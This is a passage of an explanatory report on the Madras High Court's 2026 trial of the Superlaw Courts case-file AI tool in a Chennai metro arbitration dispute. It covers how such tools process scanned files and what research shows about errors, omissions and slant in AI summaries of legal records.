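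Read strictly, the cut-off also limits how much the judge could gain from the tool. He might realise only while writing his reasons that the outcome depended on whether the tribunal had seen a particular certificate. A search tool should answer that quickly, but the draft would already have gone out, so he would have to search the file by hand, ask counsel or rely on his earlier notes. The log was to include the court's questions, so he evidently expected to put some to the tool before the draft went out.

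There is a good reason for the strict reading, though. If the judge stops consulting the tool before he starts to weigh the case, nobody has to wonder whether a chatbot's answer swayed the decision. He would still have the AI-assisted statement of facts in front of him as he wrote, but both sides would already have had a chance to correct it.

### The February timetable

The week of use would have run to about 4 February, eight days before the final hearing was due to begin on 12 February. Bar and Bench mentions a detailed schedule for the arguments but does not give it. According to Supreme Today, the petitioners in petitions 250 and 251 of 2022 were to finish their submissions by 13 February, and reply arguments were to follow on 17 and 18 February at 2.15 p.m. Supreme Today is careless about the history of the dispute, but its dates agree with the start that the other outlets report, and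 it has no obvious reason to invent a starting time.

The quoted passages show that the judge took up the matter on 28 January, saw the demonstration and fixed the hearing for about two weeks later. Raw Law says he postponed the final hearing so that counsel could evaluate the tool, which may be true, but the passages don't confirm it.

The reported schedule has no date for the draft order. Since the draft was to include both sides' arguments, a complete version could hardly go out before the replies ended on 18 February, unless whoever prepared it worked from written submissions. The checking and then the judgment would follow. Even if everything went to plan, the trial of the tool would have continued well beyond the one week that the press reports emphasise.

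### Whether this was the first case

Justice Anand Venkatesh wrote that this was the first case in which "the assistance of Artificial Intelligence is going to be used by the Court". Bar and Bench interpreted "the Court" as the Madras High Court. Supreme Today reported it as the first such deployment "in an Indian court". Raw Law claimed only that no Indian court had formally acknowledged and regulated structured AI assistance before.

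The national claim is wrong if it refers to AI in Indian courts generally. The Ministry of Law and Justice told parliament that the Supreme Court had been using AI to transcribe oral arguments since February 2023. By May 2024, judges in Punjab and Haryana and in Manipur had included ChatGPT's answers in their orders. Raw Law's version is also wrong, because the Kerala High Court had issued a policy on AI for its district courts in July 2025 and had then required those courts to record witness testimony with Adalat AI.

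SUPACE, the Supreme Court's 2021 research portal, was built to search the papers of a pending case for the judge, so it bears on the national claim even if the other tools did not do this. A commentary published by SCC Online says that the portal retrieves facts from the documents litigants submit, and that its use is limited to criminal matters before the Delhi and Bombay High Courts. The government's press office has said that the portal is experimental and that judges do not regularly use it. Both accounts could be true if a few judges in those courts were trying it out, but then Superlaw Courts was not the first tool of its type to reach an Indian High Court. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) also reported, almost two months before the Madras order, that Indian judges were testing AI research and translation tools on multilingual case files.

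The procedure does seem to be new in India. No earlier Indian case has come to light in which a judge showed the tool to both sides in open court, obtained their agreement before using it, promised to publish every question and offered them the AI-assisted text to correct. The earlier judges who used ChatGPT disclosed it only in the finished order. A claim to be first could still be true if limited to this procedure, even though SUPACE already existed.

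When Justice Anand Venkatesh wrote "the Court" in the sentence about the first case, he may have meant the whole Madras High Court or just his own courtroom, rather than courts across India. Indian judges often use "this Court" to mean themselves on the bench. He wrote in the same order that the tool "was demonstrated before this Court", and he was sitting alone. Nothing in the public record contradicts either reading. The High Court's translated judgments do not contradict them, because software that translates a finished judgment does not help the judge decide the case.

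The next sentence of the order also makes it unlikely that the judge was boasting. It begins with "Hence" and records the agreement that both sides would receive a draft. The court had not done this before, so as a precaution he would let the parties check the result.

### After the order

The Hindu, Sourav and LatestLaws had published reports by 2 February, before the week of use was over. LatestLaws wrote that the High Court "has adopted" the system, but at that point the court had seen a demonstration and approved a plan. The demonstration, the note and the order are still the only steps confirmed in the public record.

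As of early December 2026, no report by counsel, interaction log, draft order or final judgment in the case appears to have become public, and neither does any later order that mentions the tool. It is not publicly known whether the hearing began on 12 February, whether counsel used Superlaw Courts for the full week or barely opened it, or what, if anything, they told the judge in court about how well it worked.

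Slow publication is unlikely to explain a gap of this length. Shriram EPC (2026), an engineering company, disclosed to the stock exchange an order that Justice Anand Venkatesh passed on 19 February 2026, the day after the last date in the metro timetable. That order went online four days later. If he had written an order about the AI trial that month, it would probably have appeared about as quickly. He may not have written one, since a judge can hear an oral report and go straight to the arguments.

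The Shriram EPC order also shows that he was still handling execution petitions when the metro arguments were due to end. The metro batch included two such petitions. In the following months, at least part of this work passed to another judge. The Madras High Court's *M/S.Nevyveli Lignite ... vs M/S.Ansaldo Energia, S.P.A* (2026) records that Justice K. Kumaresh Babu reserved judgment on a section 34 petition on 4 August, meaning that the hearing had ended and a written decision would follow.

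Neither document shows who now has the metro petitions. If Justice Anand Venkatesh heard all the arguments in February and reserved judgment, he would ordinarily deliver it himself, even after moving to other work. If the hearing was postponed, the petitions may have gone to a colleague, who would have to hear the arguments from the start. It is hard to guess whether that judge would continue with Superlaw Courts, because the arrangement depended on the parties' agreement and on Justice Venkatesh's willingness to publish his questions.

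A long wait for a judgment would not be unusual. Justice Kumaresh Babu delivered the Neyveli Lignite decision almost four months after reserving it, and the RS Development decision after about two. The RS Development petition dates from 2022, like the four in the metro batch, and the Madras High Court decided it only in November 2026. By early December, however, more than nine months had passed since the last listed hearing date in the metro case, much longer than he took over either decision. The hearing may have been delayed, the case may have settled, or the press and the public databases may have missed a judgment.

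Justice Anand Venkatesh remains on the court. Arul (2026), in *HC Judge Calls for Overhaul of Arbitration Ecosystem*, reported on 20 November that he had spoken at a Chennai summit on technology, arbitration and resolving disputes online. He complained that arbitrators are not accountable enough, that financial institutions misuse temporary court orders and that parties rely too much on untrained arbitrators chosen case by case. Software for searching a case file would not solve these problems.

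There is no public sign that he or any other judge has used Superlaw Courts in a second case. Meanwhile, the central government has continued with its own tools. IANS (2026), in *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests*, reported on a law minister's written answer to parliament on 31 July. Six months after the Madras order, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant, which the National Informatics Centre developed to help judges with legal research, was still in pilot testing. The minister also described Digital Courts 2.1, which helps judges dictate their orders and judgments. The current phase of the government's programme to computerise the courts sets aside 53.57 crore rupees for AI and other new technology.

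## How the tool turns scanned files into answers

Bar and Bench and Sourav reported the January order without naming the maker of Superlaw Courts. The maker is almost certainly Superlaw, a startup with an office in Chennai, according to LawSikho, a legal education business that reposted one of its vacancies. In an advertisement for a student intern, Superlaw described its product as a "Case Intelligence platform validated by the Madras High Court in January 2026". The name, city, court and month all match. However, the advertisement does not use the name Superlaw Courts, and a second copy on a jobs site, Superlaw's *Legal Research Intern*, lists the employer as "SuperLawyer", probably by mistake.

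"Validated" overstates the first impression that the judge recorded after one demonstration.

Superlaw's main business is wider than searching case files. Its *Legal Researcher (Chennai)*, an undated advertisement that probably predates the order since it does not mention the court, describes a platform that helps litigators, companies' in-house lawyers and law firms do legal research, draft documents and find material in cases. Legal research means looking up statutes and past judgments, which lie outside the papers of any one case, so a tool limited to those papers has to leave it out. Superlaw Courts may be a separate program or the same platform with some functions switched off. The second arrangement would be a little less secure, because somebody could switch a function back on.

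The note the judge and counsel received describes the steps the tool takes to process a file, but the passages the press quoted leave out most of the methods. Products that search documents and answer questions about them tend to rely on the same few techniques, and Superlaw Courts probably uses some version of them.

### A workspace for the case

When a user uploads documents, the tool first creates a separate digital workspace for that case, which the note compares to "a sealed record room in judicial chambers". The comparison fits either of the two ways software companies usually do this. They can give each case its own database, or they can keep all cases in one database, label each document with its case, and have every search skip documents with the wrong label. A shared database is cheaper to run, but a programming mistake that drops the label check would let a search reach another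 case's papers.

What counts as one case also matters. The metro petitions seem to concern two contracts between the same parties and make similar complaints about each. If all the papers went into one workspace, a question about late handover could bring up a letter about the wrong contract. With two workspaces, counsel would have to ask each question twice, and somebody would have to add any letter about both contracts to each workspace.

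### Reading the scans

The contracts date from 2011, so much of the file is probably scanned paper that needs OCR. An OCR program typically straightens the picture of each page, removes specks and finds the lines of print. A model trained on many examples of printed text then identifies the most likely characters in each line. Good programs also store each word's position, so the software can highlight it in the original image, and a confidence score, so a person can check the doubtful words. The Hindu reported that the tool uses OCR but did not name the program. None of the published descriptions mentions anyone correcting the OCR output.

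Small error rates do more damage than one might expect. Take an invented example, a letter with the ten-character reference number GMJV-01582. Suppose the OCR program misreads 1% of characters and each error is independent of the others. The program reads the whole number correctly only if it gets all ten characters right, and the probability of that is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. Roughly one time in ten, then, the stored number contains a mistake, perhaps a letter O in place of the zero, and a search for the exact number misses that page.

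Other letters may cite the same number. If it appears in three places, the chance that the program misreads all three is about 0.096^3, or less than one in a thousand, so a lawyer could find a letter that mentions the missing one and trace it from there.

OCR errors cluster on faint carbon copies, crooked scans, stamps and handwriting. At the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more of the reference numbers intact than independent errors would, because most pages are clean, but they can make a bad page almost unsearchable. A lawyer whose argument depends on a faded site diary may therefore be unable to find passages in it by searching, even when the average error rate is low.

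A page about delayed access to the Saidapet site will still match a search on that subject if one word is garbled, but a misread date or sum of money can make the answer wrong. If the program reads "23 July" as "28 July", a spelling check won't catch the error because both are valid dates. Even if every later step works correctly, the answer will give the wrong day while citing the right letter. The reader would discover the mistake only by looking at the scan. According to the note, users can trace outputs to identifiable parts of the record, but it is unclear whether a click opens the scanned page or only the OCR text.

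### Grouping and duplicates

The tool next groups related materials and removes duplicates, according to Bar and Bench. Software can group documents by picking out each one's date, sender, recipient and type, or by comparing their contents for similarities. A complaint, the reply to it and the minutes of the meeting where the parties discussed it might form one group.

Which papers belong together can depend on which side is sorting them. Gammon's lawyers might put a payment certificate with the claim for unpaid work, while CMRL's lawyers might put it with the evidence of slow progress. This is harmless as long as the groups are only a convenience, but it would matter more if the tool searched some groups and skipped others.

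Arbitration files contain many duplicates. Both sides exhibit the same letter before the tribunal, and then someone attaches it again to a court petition. Unless the duplicates are removed, five copies of one letter could take up five of the twenty search results.

Identical computer files are easy to detect. The software calculates a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and two identical files always produce the same code. Two scans of one sheet of paper, however, differ in thousands of tiny dots and so have different hashes. For these the software has to compare the text. A common method splits each document into short runs of consecutive words and calculates the Jaccard similarity:

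J = (runs that both documents contain) / (distinct runs that appear in either)

The developer chooses a cut-off score above which the software treats two documents as the same. Suppose one copy of a letter has 200 runs, and a second copy has the same 200 plus five more because someone stamped it "received under protest". The similarity is 200/205, or about 98%. With most cut-offs, the software would treat these copies as duplicates and might keep the one without the stamp.

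Removing duplicates carries a further risk in a section 34 case, where the judge often needs to know whether the tribunal had a document in front of it. Suppose identical copies of a letter appear as a tribunal exhibit and as an attachment to the court petition, and the tool keeps only the attachment. A lawyer who found it might conclude that the tribunal had never seen the letter. The tool can avoid this by hiding the extra copies and listing everywhere the letter appears in the file. Bar and Bench's summary says only that the tool "removes duplicates", which could mean hiding or deleting them.

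### Dividing documents into excerpts

The tool then divides each document into excerpts that it can find and show separately. Supreme Today calls this "chunking", the software industry's term. The crudest method cuts the text at every page break or after a fixed number of words. According to the note, the tool instead produces "logically coherent" excerpts, which would normally mean that it follows the document's headings, numbered paragraphs and clauses.

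For example, a contract clause might begin at the foot of page 41 by entitling the contractor to more time if the client hands over a site late, then continue at the top of page 42 with "provided that the contractor gives notice within 28 days". A tool that split the text at page breaks could find the first half alone and present the right to extra time as unconditional. Keeping the clause whole would let the tool show the condition too.

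Developers have to decide how long each excerpt should be. Short excerpts make search results more precise but lose context. A paragraph that begins "The said site remained inaccessible" is of little use if the site is named in the paragraph before. Long excerpts keep the context, but the search may miss a passage if only one of its sentences is relevant. Many developers let neighbouring excerpts overlap by a few sentences, or attach the document's title and date to each one.

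Tables are particularly hard to split into excerpts. In a construction case, much of the evidence is in measurement sheets and payment schedules, where a number can't be understood without its row and column headings. If an excerpt begins halfway down a table, the headings may be left in a different excerpt. Splitting also depends on the earlier OCR step, because software that follows paragraph numbers can't follow them if the OCR has misread them.

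### Two ways of searching

The tool indexes the excerpts so that it does not have to read the entire file again for each question. A keyword index works like the index of a book, listing every word along with the excerpts that contain it. To rank the results, most keyword systems give more weight to rare words. One common measure of a word's weight is

weight = ln(N / n)

where N is the total number of excerpts, n is the number that contain the word and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a file has 10,000 excerpts, of which 5,000 contain "tunnel" and 50 contain "Saidapet". The weight of "tunnel" is ln 2, or about 0.7, while that of "Saidapet" is ln 200, or about 5.3. An excerpt that mentions Saidapet therefore moves much further up the list, which is what someone asking about the Saidapet tunnel would want.

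Keyword search finds names and reference numbers well but handles synonyms poorly. A lawyer who searches for "late handover" can miss a letter complaining of "delay in giving possession" because the two phrases have no words in common.

Vector search gets round this by comparing meanings. A model converts each excerpt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and converts the user's question in the same way. The model's training has taught it to give similar numbers to passages with similar meanings, so "late handover" and "delay in giving possession" should come out close together. The software usually measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

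cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

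In a made-up example with only two numbers per vector, the question is (3, 4) and one excerpt is (4, 3). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For another excerpt, (4, −3), the dot product with the question is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is zero and the software would rank it far below the first.

Vector search can confuse statements with opposite meanings. "CMRL granted the extension" and "CMRL refused the extension" tend to score as very similar because they are about the same subject and use nearly the same words. Vector search also handles reference numbers poorly, because a number like GMJV-01582 has no meaning for the model to capture.

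Developers often run both searches and merge the results because each method makes up for the other's weaknesses. Some add a slower model that compares each top result with the question and reorders them by relevance. Superlaw Courts accepts questions as well as search terms, which suggests some form of vector search, although a language model could also turn a question into keywords first. The published descriptions mention only searchable, indexed records.

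### What a search finds and what it misses

Before the tool writes an answer, it finds the excerpts that bear on the question. This step is called retrieval. Precision and recall measure how well the search did. Precision is the share of the returned excerpts that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant excerpts in the file that the search returned.

In a second invented example, 40 excerpts in the file are relevant to the late handover of a station site. A lawyer asks about the handover, and the tool returns 20 excerpts, of which 18 are relevant.

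- Precision = 18/20 = 90%
- Recall = 18/40 = 45%

The lawyer would probably be pleased with this search, because nearly everything on the screen is useful. But she cannot tell from the results that the tool left out 22 relevant excerpts. Some may repeat what she has already read, but one may be the letter in which CMRL admits the delay.

A tool that returns only 20 excerpts could not have done much better here, because even if all 20 were relevant, recall would be only 50%. If it returned 200 excerpts and found 38 of the 40 relevant passages, recall would rise to 95% and precision would fall to 19%. She would have to look through 162 irrelevant passages, which is tedious but may still be much quicker than reading the file. Nobody has published how many excerpts Superlaw Courts returns or whether the user can ask for more.

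The right balance between precision and recall depends on the legal question. If a lawyer wants one document to support a tribunal's finding, high precision helps, and the first good result may be enough. A judge inclined to accept that *no* evidence supports the finding needs recall close to 100%, because a single missed letter could prove that conclusion wrong.

Precision is easy to check because the user can read the results and count the relevant ones. Measuring recall requires knowing what the search missed, which a user can estimate by reading a random sample of the excerpts the tool did not return. Suppose the file has 10,000 excerpts and the search returned 20, as in the example, leaving 22 relevant ones among the other 9,980. A sample of 500 would contain about one relevant excerpt on average, and roughly a third of such samples would contain none. Counsel could read 500 excerpts,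 find nothing relevant and wrongly conclude that the search had been complete.

Searching for letters that counsel already remember is quicker and gives a rough estimate of recall on those letters. The estimate would probably be too high for the rest of the file, because lawyers tend to remember prominent documents, which other letters are likely to cite by date and number.

### The AI Partner

Once the tool has its excerpts, a component called the "AI Partner" writes the answer. According to the note, it should only restate or summarise those excerpts in clear language, without adding facts, making assumptions or reasoning about the law.

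Developers call the usual technique retrieval-augmented generation. The software combines instructions, the retrieved excerpts and the user's question into one long text, and labels each excerpt with its document and page. A language model receives this text and writes an answer, using the labels as citations. For example, if a user asked when CMRL handed over a certain site, and the excerpts were a complaint from March and a certificate dated 2 June, a good answer would state that the certificate records a handover on 2 June and that the joint venture had complained in March. Each statement would link to its source.

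This gives the model a better source than its memory, but it can still draw on what it learned in training, which includes a great deal about construction contracts and perhaps something about the Chennai metro itself. The sealed workspace controls which documents reach the model, while only the instructions keep it from using what it learned elsewhere. Models usually follow such instructions, but because they write by predicting likely words, a model might fill in a missing year with a likely one. The note's claim that the AI Partner "cannot introduce new facts" is therefore best read as a design goal.

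Superlaw could come closer to guaranteeing that the tool's answers match the source. If the tool only copied passages, ordinary software could check every word, but the tool couldn't write summaries. As a compromise, the model could write freely and software could then check each quotation, date and figure against the excerpts. The published passages mention no such check.

Even an accurate restatement can involve some interpretation. If the joint venture wrote in a letter, "We remain unable to mobilise at the said location," a summary might render this as a complaint that CMRL had not handed over the site. That is a natural reading, but the joint venture might have been waiting for its own machine. According to the note, the tool does not "interpret intent", but it is hard to see how any summary of business letters could avoid doing so completely. The safest summaries stay close to the original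 wording, which also makes them less useful.

Some questions need more than a summary. To say how many days late a handover was, the AI Partner would have to find the due date and the actual date and subtract one from the other. If the parties disagree about whether an extension moved the due date, it would also have to accept one party's date over the other's. Under the note's limits, it should give the dates and leave the rest to the lawyers.

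Neither the quoted parts of the note nor Superlaw's job advertisements name the language model behind the AI Partner. The advertisement for a legal researcher mentions building "training datasets" with the company's engineers. This could mean that Superlaw adapts an existing model to Indian legal documents, or that it trains only a smaller component, such as the one that ranks search results. A startup is unlikely to have built a large language model from scratch because of the cost, so the AI Partner probably runs on a bigger company's model.

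If so, another company's computers may have handled the parties' papers. The tool's behaviour could also change without any decision by Superlaw. If the supplier replaced its model with a newer one, the same question about the same excerpts could produce a different summary, and counsel's week of testing would then be little guide to the version used to help with the draft order. The interaction log would contain the questions and responses, but to explain a bad answer, someone would also need to know which excerpts the tool had retrieved and which version of the model had processed them.

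Another Indian legal service, the research database SCC Online, has been more open about its software. Microsoft's promotional page *Revolutionizing Legal Research with AI-Powered Insight* lists the components the service uses, including Azure AI Search, which handles keyword and vector search, and Document Intelligence, which includes OCR. Lawyers can use this list to look up the known limits of each component, but it is not evidence that the service gives good answers.

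### When the tool replies "not found"

According to the note, the tool will report when the record lacks an answer. This promise appears under the heading "No hallucination or gap-filling", as quoted by Supreme Today. The feature is sensible because a language model without such an instruction will often produce some answer to almost any question.

TNPSC Thervupettagam's *Use of AI in the Madras High Court* (2026), a summary for people studying for Tamil Nadu's civil service examinations, gives a second version of the promise, in which the tool notifies users when the *retrieved material* does not support an answer. The two versions describe different situations. The AI Partner works from the excerpts that the search returned, so it can check whether those excerpts contain an answer. It can determine whether the whole record contains one only if nothing went wrong in the earlier steps.

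Developers usually produce this kind of reply in two stages. First, the software discards excerpts whose similarity to the question falls below a cut-off, and if none are left, it reports that it found nothing. Second, developers instruct the language model to decline if the remaining excerpts do not answer the question. If the cut-off is too high, the tool can discard a relevant letter because of its odd wording, and if it is too low, weakly related excerpts reach the model, which may use them to give an unsupported answer. Developers have to find a suitable cut-off by testing, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 can mean a close match with one vector model and a poor match with another.

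A false "not found" could arise at almost any step. OCR might have misread the reference number, as it would about one time in ten in the first invented example. The software might have discarded the stamped copy of a letter as a duplicate, or separated a figure from its column heading. Or the right excerpt might have ranked twenty-first when the tool passed on only the top twenty.

The note partly covers this, since it says the tool will give the reply when the record does not contain the information "in a traceable form". A handwritten site diary that OCR could not read is part of the record, and a judge can read it, but the software may not be able to trace its contents. The reply would then be correct under the note's wording but still mislead anyone who took it to mean that no such evidence existed.

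That mistake is easy to make in a section 34 case. If CMRL's lawyers argued that no evidence supported a finding of delay, a "not found" reply to the judge's question would seem to confirm their argument. He would do better to rephrase the question, ask the joint venture's counsel where the evidence is, and check the site diaries himself. The tool could help by listing the pages that OCR had read badly, so he knew where to start, but none of the published descriptions mentions such a list.

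## Where AI summaries of a case file can go wrong

The promise of "no hallucination" in the note on Superlaw Courts is a design goal, not a test result. Testing it would require asking the tool questions with known answers and counting the wrong replies. Nobody has published such a count, and a week of unstructured use by counsel was unlikely to produce one.

Invention is also only one of the ways in which a summary could mislead the judge. Suppose the metro file contained a certificate recording that CMRL handed over a station site on 2 June (the certificate is invented). Four things could go wrong:

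- The OCR program reads the date as 12 June, and the summary repeats it.
- The search misses the certificate, so the summary leaves out the handover.
- The summary cites the certificate for a statement that CMRL admitted causing delay, although the certificate contains no admission.
- Every sentence is accurate, but the summary describes five of the joint venture's complaints about the site and only one of CMRL's replies.

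The promise that the tool will not hallucinate covers only the false admission. A careful reader could catch both that mistake and the wrong date by opening the certificate. The missing certificate and the lopsided selection are harder to notice because nothing in the summary is false.

### How AI tools compare with lawyers

The best-known error rates for legal AI come from legal research tools, which are a different type of product. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading research tools and found that they hallucinated more than 17 per cent of the time, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026). That figure is now mostly out of date. In October 2025, Vals AI tested three legal research products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law for *VLAIR*, its series of tests of legal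 AI products. All four AI products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

A legal research tool has to find the right law in a huge collection and distinguish a binding judgment from a dissent or an overruled case, whereas a tool limited to the case record searches one file and does not have to rank courts. It should also be less likely to invent precedents like those that have appeared in Indian decisions. But if a party's written submissions cite a fictitious judgment, the tool could accurately repeat the false citation.

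An earlier Vals AI test, from February 2025, is more relevant to the Madras trial because it supplied the documents along with the questions. Eight law firms contributed more than 500 samples of real work, with model answers and lists of points that a correct answer should contain. Four AI products attempted the tasks their makers had chosen to enter. Independent lawyers did the same work within two weeks, without knowing they were part of a study. Some questions involved documents of 100 to 900 pages. A language model marked each listed point as present or absent, and the scores below are the percentage of points present.

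| Task | Lawyers | AI products, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 72.7% to 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 58.9% to 77.2% |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 64.8% to 77.8% |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2% | 66.9% to 80.2% |

These results are good evidence for a common defence of AI summaries, that people leave things out too. The lawyers' summaries contained only about half the points the law firms wanted. But the best AI product still failed on nearly a quarter of them. It only equalled the lawyers on chronologies, which are probably the task most like the factual part of a draft order.

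These results call for caution, partly because vendors could withdraw from any task before publication, and LexisNexis withdrew from all of them. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one participant was its customer. A longer summary has more chances to include a listed point, so some of the products' lead may come from length. The lawyers in the test had not seen the documents before, whereas counsel in the metro case had probably known theirs for years.

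### Citations that do not support the statement

A link to a real page can make a false statement look reliable. Farzi and colleagues give the example of a summary that described a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The testimony it cited mentioned $10 million but did not say that the policy was for life insurance. A hurried reader who clicked the link would see the right figure and might not notice that the type of policy was missing.

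*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should ask whether a source, given its status, justifies the particular claim resting on it, instead of treating hallucination mainly as the invention of cases. The paper is about legal authorities, but the idea applies just as well to a case file. A statement that CMRL handed over a site four months late could come from the joint venture's claim, a witness, the tribunal's findings or a signed certificate. A summary that takes the statement from the claim and presents it as fact has turned an allegation into a finding, even though the citation is genuine and the words match. In a section 34 case, this is probably the most dangerous of the four errors.

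Invented facts may be a small part of the problem. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, reports a manual review of 25 claims by one model that the reference answers did not support. Only two were hallucinations. Another eight missed the point of the question, six were irrelevant and six gave unnecessary detail. These proportions are rough because the sample is small and comes entirely from the least accurate of the three models. Still, a judge using such a tool might spend more time discarding true but useless material than correcting false statements.

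### Documents that the summary leaves out

In the February 2025 test, Vals AI asked the products to extract all text about warranty disclaimers from a document that contained three such clauses. Every product found at least one, but none found all three. Vals AI noted that the tools often stopped after one relevant clause. A judge deciding whether the tribunal ignored vital evidence could not rely on such a search.

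Researchers at Seoul National University and the Korean company KT studied omissions more systematically in *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of 1,414 true-or-false items based on Korean judicial work. To test for omissions, they removed legally important elements from correct answers, such as summaries, and asked 13 language models to judge the result. They scored the models with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

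F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated F1 separately for the "true" and "false" labels and averaged the two. A perfect score is 1, and a coin toss would score about 0.5 if the two labels were equally common. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 0.933 on items with invented content but only 0.533 on items with omissions. All 13 models together averaged 0.450 on omissions.

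In one item, the Korean Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The model Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that gave this outcome correctly but left out the evidence of incapacity and the court's answer to the lower court. Someone reading only the summary would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The scores probably understate the models' ability. The models had to judge ready-made statements in very short answers, which left almost no room to reason in writing. A model could also notice a gap in a summary and still answer "true", because an incomplete summary is not exactly false. The test does not show how often the models' own summaries would leave something out, since they did not write the ones they judged. It does suggest that asking a language model whether a draft order is correct would be a poor way to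 find what the draft omits.

*TriBench-Ko* also used published court decisions, which are clean text. It therefore did not test for errors caused by misread scans, and a tool that did well on the benchmark could still fail on a faded site diary.

### Accurate summaries that favour one side

An American judge's experiment comes closest to what Justice Anand Venkatesh approved. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes trying a tool called Merlin on the papers of a Texas voting-rights trial he had presided over. The case had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. His staff uploaded about a thousand documents to a site set up for that case alone, and Merlin had no access to a legal database. He asked it to draft findings only after he had published his own.

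His first request concerned a restriction on paid canvassing near postal ballots. Merlin produced 1,685 summaries covering all the documents, then wrote a 12-page answer based on them. With this method, a fact missing from the summaries cannot easily be recovered in the final answer. Only two or three pages were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the law, and some of that material concerned parties who had already left the case.

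Merlin also adopted the legal test that the plaintiffs had proposed. Rodriguez eventually applied the same test, but he suspected that the tool had chosen it "simply because they filed more briefs than the defendants". He did not check this, for instance by removing some of the briefs and asking again. If he was right, the number of documents from each side could also skew a summary in a construction dispute. A contractor who complained every week would leave many more letters than a client who answered once a month, and a summary that gave more weight to the side with more letters would make the complaints look better founded.

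A larger study found mixed evidence of slant. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two language models write 1,600 summaries of 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Each model summarised every judgment four times, once with no assigned role, once for a judge, and once for the lawyer on each side (in criminal cases, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer). Other language models then listed the facts in each judgment, labelled them as favourable or unfavourable to one side, and checked which ones each summary included.

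The researchers measured slant by subtracting the share of unfavourable facts included from the share of favourable ones. When models summarised criminal cases as defence lawyers, the difference was 1.2 or 4.1 percentage points, depending on which model scored the summaries. Summaries written with no assigned role leaned further towards the defence, by 4.7 or 4.8 points. These differences are small, with wide variation around them, and do not fully support the researchers' conclusion that models favour the side whose role they play.

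The pattern was much clearer to three people with Swiss legal training, who reviewed summaries of ten of the judgments. In the criminal cases, they judged every defence summary by OpenAI's o1 model to be favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. The sample is small, and the model was instructed to present arguments for the defence. But the readers may have responded to order and wording, which a count of facts would miss. A neutral request from a court should produce less slant than a request to act as defence counsel, but the Swiss results don't show that it would produce none.

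The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *TriBench-Ko* included leading instructions that pushed the models towards a particular position. GPT-5.4 scored 0.830 on those items, below its score for spotting invented content. A judge who asks "How did CMRL delay the handover?" may therefore get a more one-sided answer than a judge who asks what each side did and when.

### Whether people catch the errors

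The order relied on people to correct the tool, and a trial in the United States offers some evidence that this can work. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool for debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). Court staff there have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4 per cent had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment altogether.

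Their tool resembles the likely design of Superlaw Courts, with OCR, retrieval and a language model that extracts quotations. It adds a check by ordinary software, which looks for each quotation in the original filing, replaces it with the exact text, and discards it if no match is found. The model writes its recommendation only after this check.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the tool. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. They also did slightly better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, although that difference was not statistically significant. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

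Students in both groups were less successful at noticing missing evidence. One requirement was proof of every transfer of the debt from one owner to the next. They caught only half of the failures to meet it, although there were just six.

The metro case would be a harder test because it involves checking a long narrative drawn from a file that people would rather not read in full. The debt cases averaged about 55 pages, and the students answered fixed yes-or-no questions. The trial supports the claim that a judge can use citations to go back to the source and correct an error, but only when the tool has found the source.

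Worledge and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help with legal complaints. When the AI highlighted the important passages, the students needed 30 per cent less time, with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. If the same were true in Madras, the search function of Superlaw Courts would be more useful to the judge than its summaries, and less risky.

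### How well the order's safeguards would work

Nobody has tested the order's four main safeguards together, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on the studies above and on how such tools work.

| Error | Both sides check the draft | Links to passages | Interaction log | AI use ends with the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread text | Useful if counsel know the correct date or figure | Useful if the link opens the scan | Little use | No use |
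| Missed passage | Useful for documents counsel remember | No use | Shows what nobody asked | Rules out a later search |
| Unsupported statement | Very useful | Very useful | Preserves the faulty answer | Stops new ones only |
| Slanted selection | Useful, but may start an argument | Little use | Can expose a leading question | Stops new ones only |

Checking by both sides is probably the best of the four because it has some effect on every type of error. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and they know the case. Knowing the original makes errors much easier to spot. According to Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’*, Justice K.V. Viswanathan of the Supreme Court of India once looked at a Hindi translation of his first judgment there. AI had translated "leave granted", which means that the court will hear the appeal, as a phrase meaning that a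 holiday had been approved. He could spot the mistake immediately, but a litigant who read only Hindi might have been baffled.

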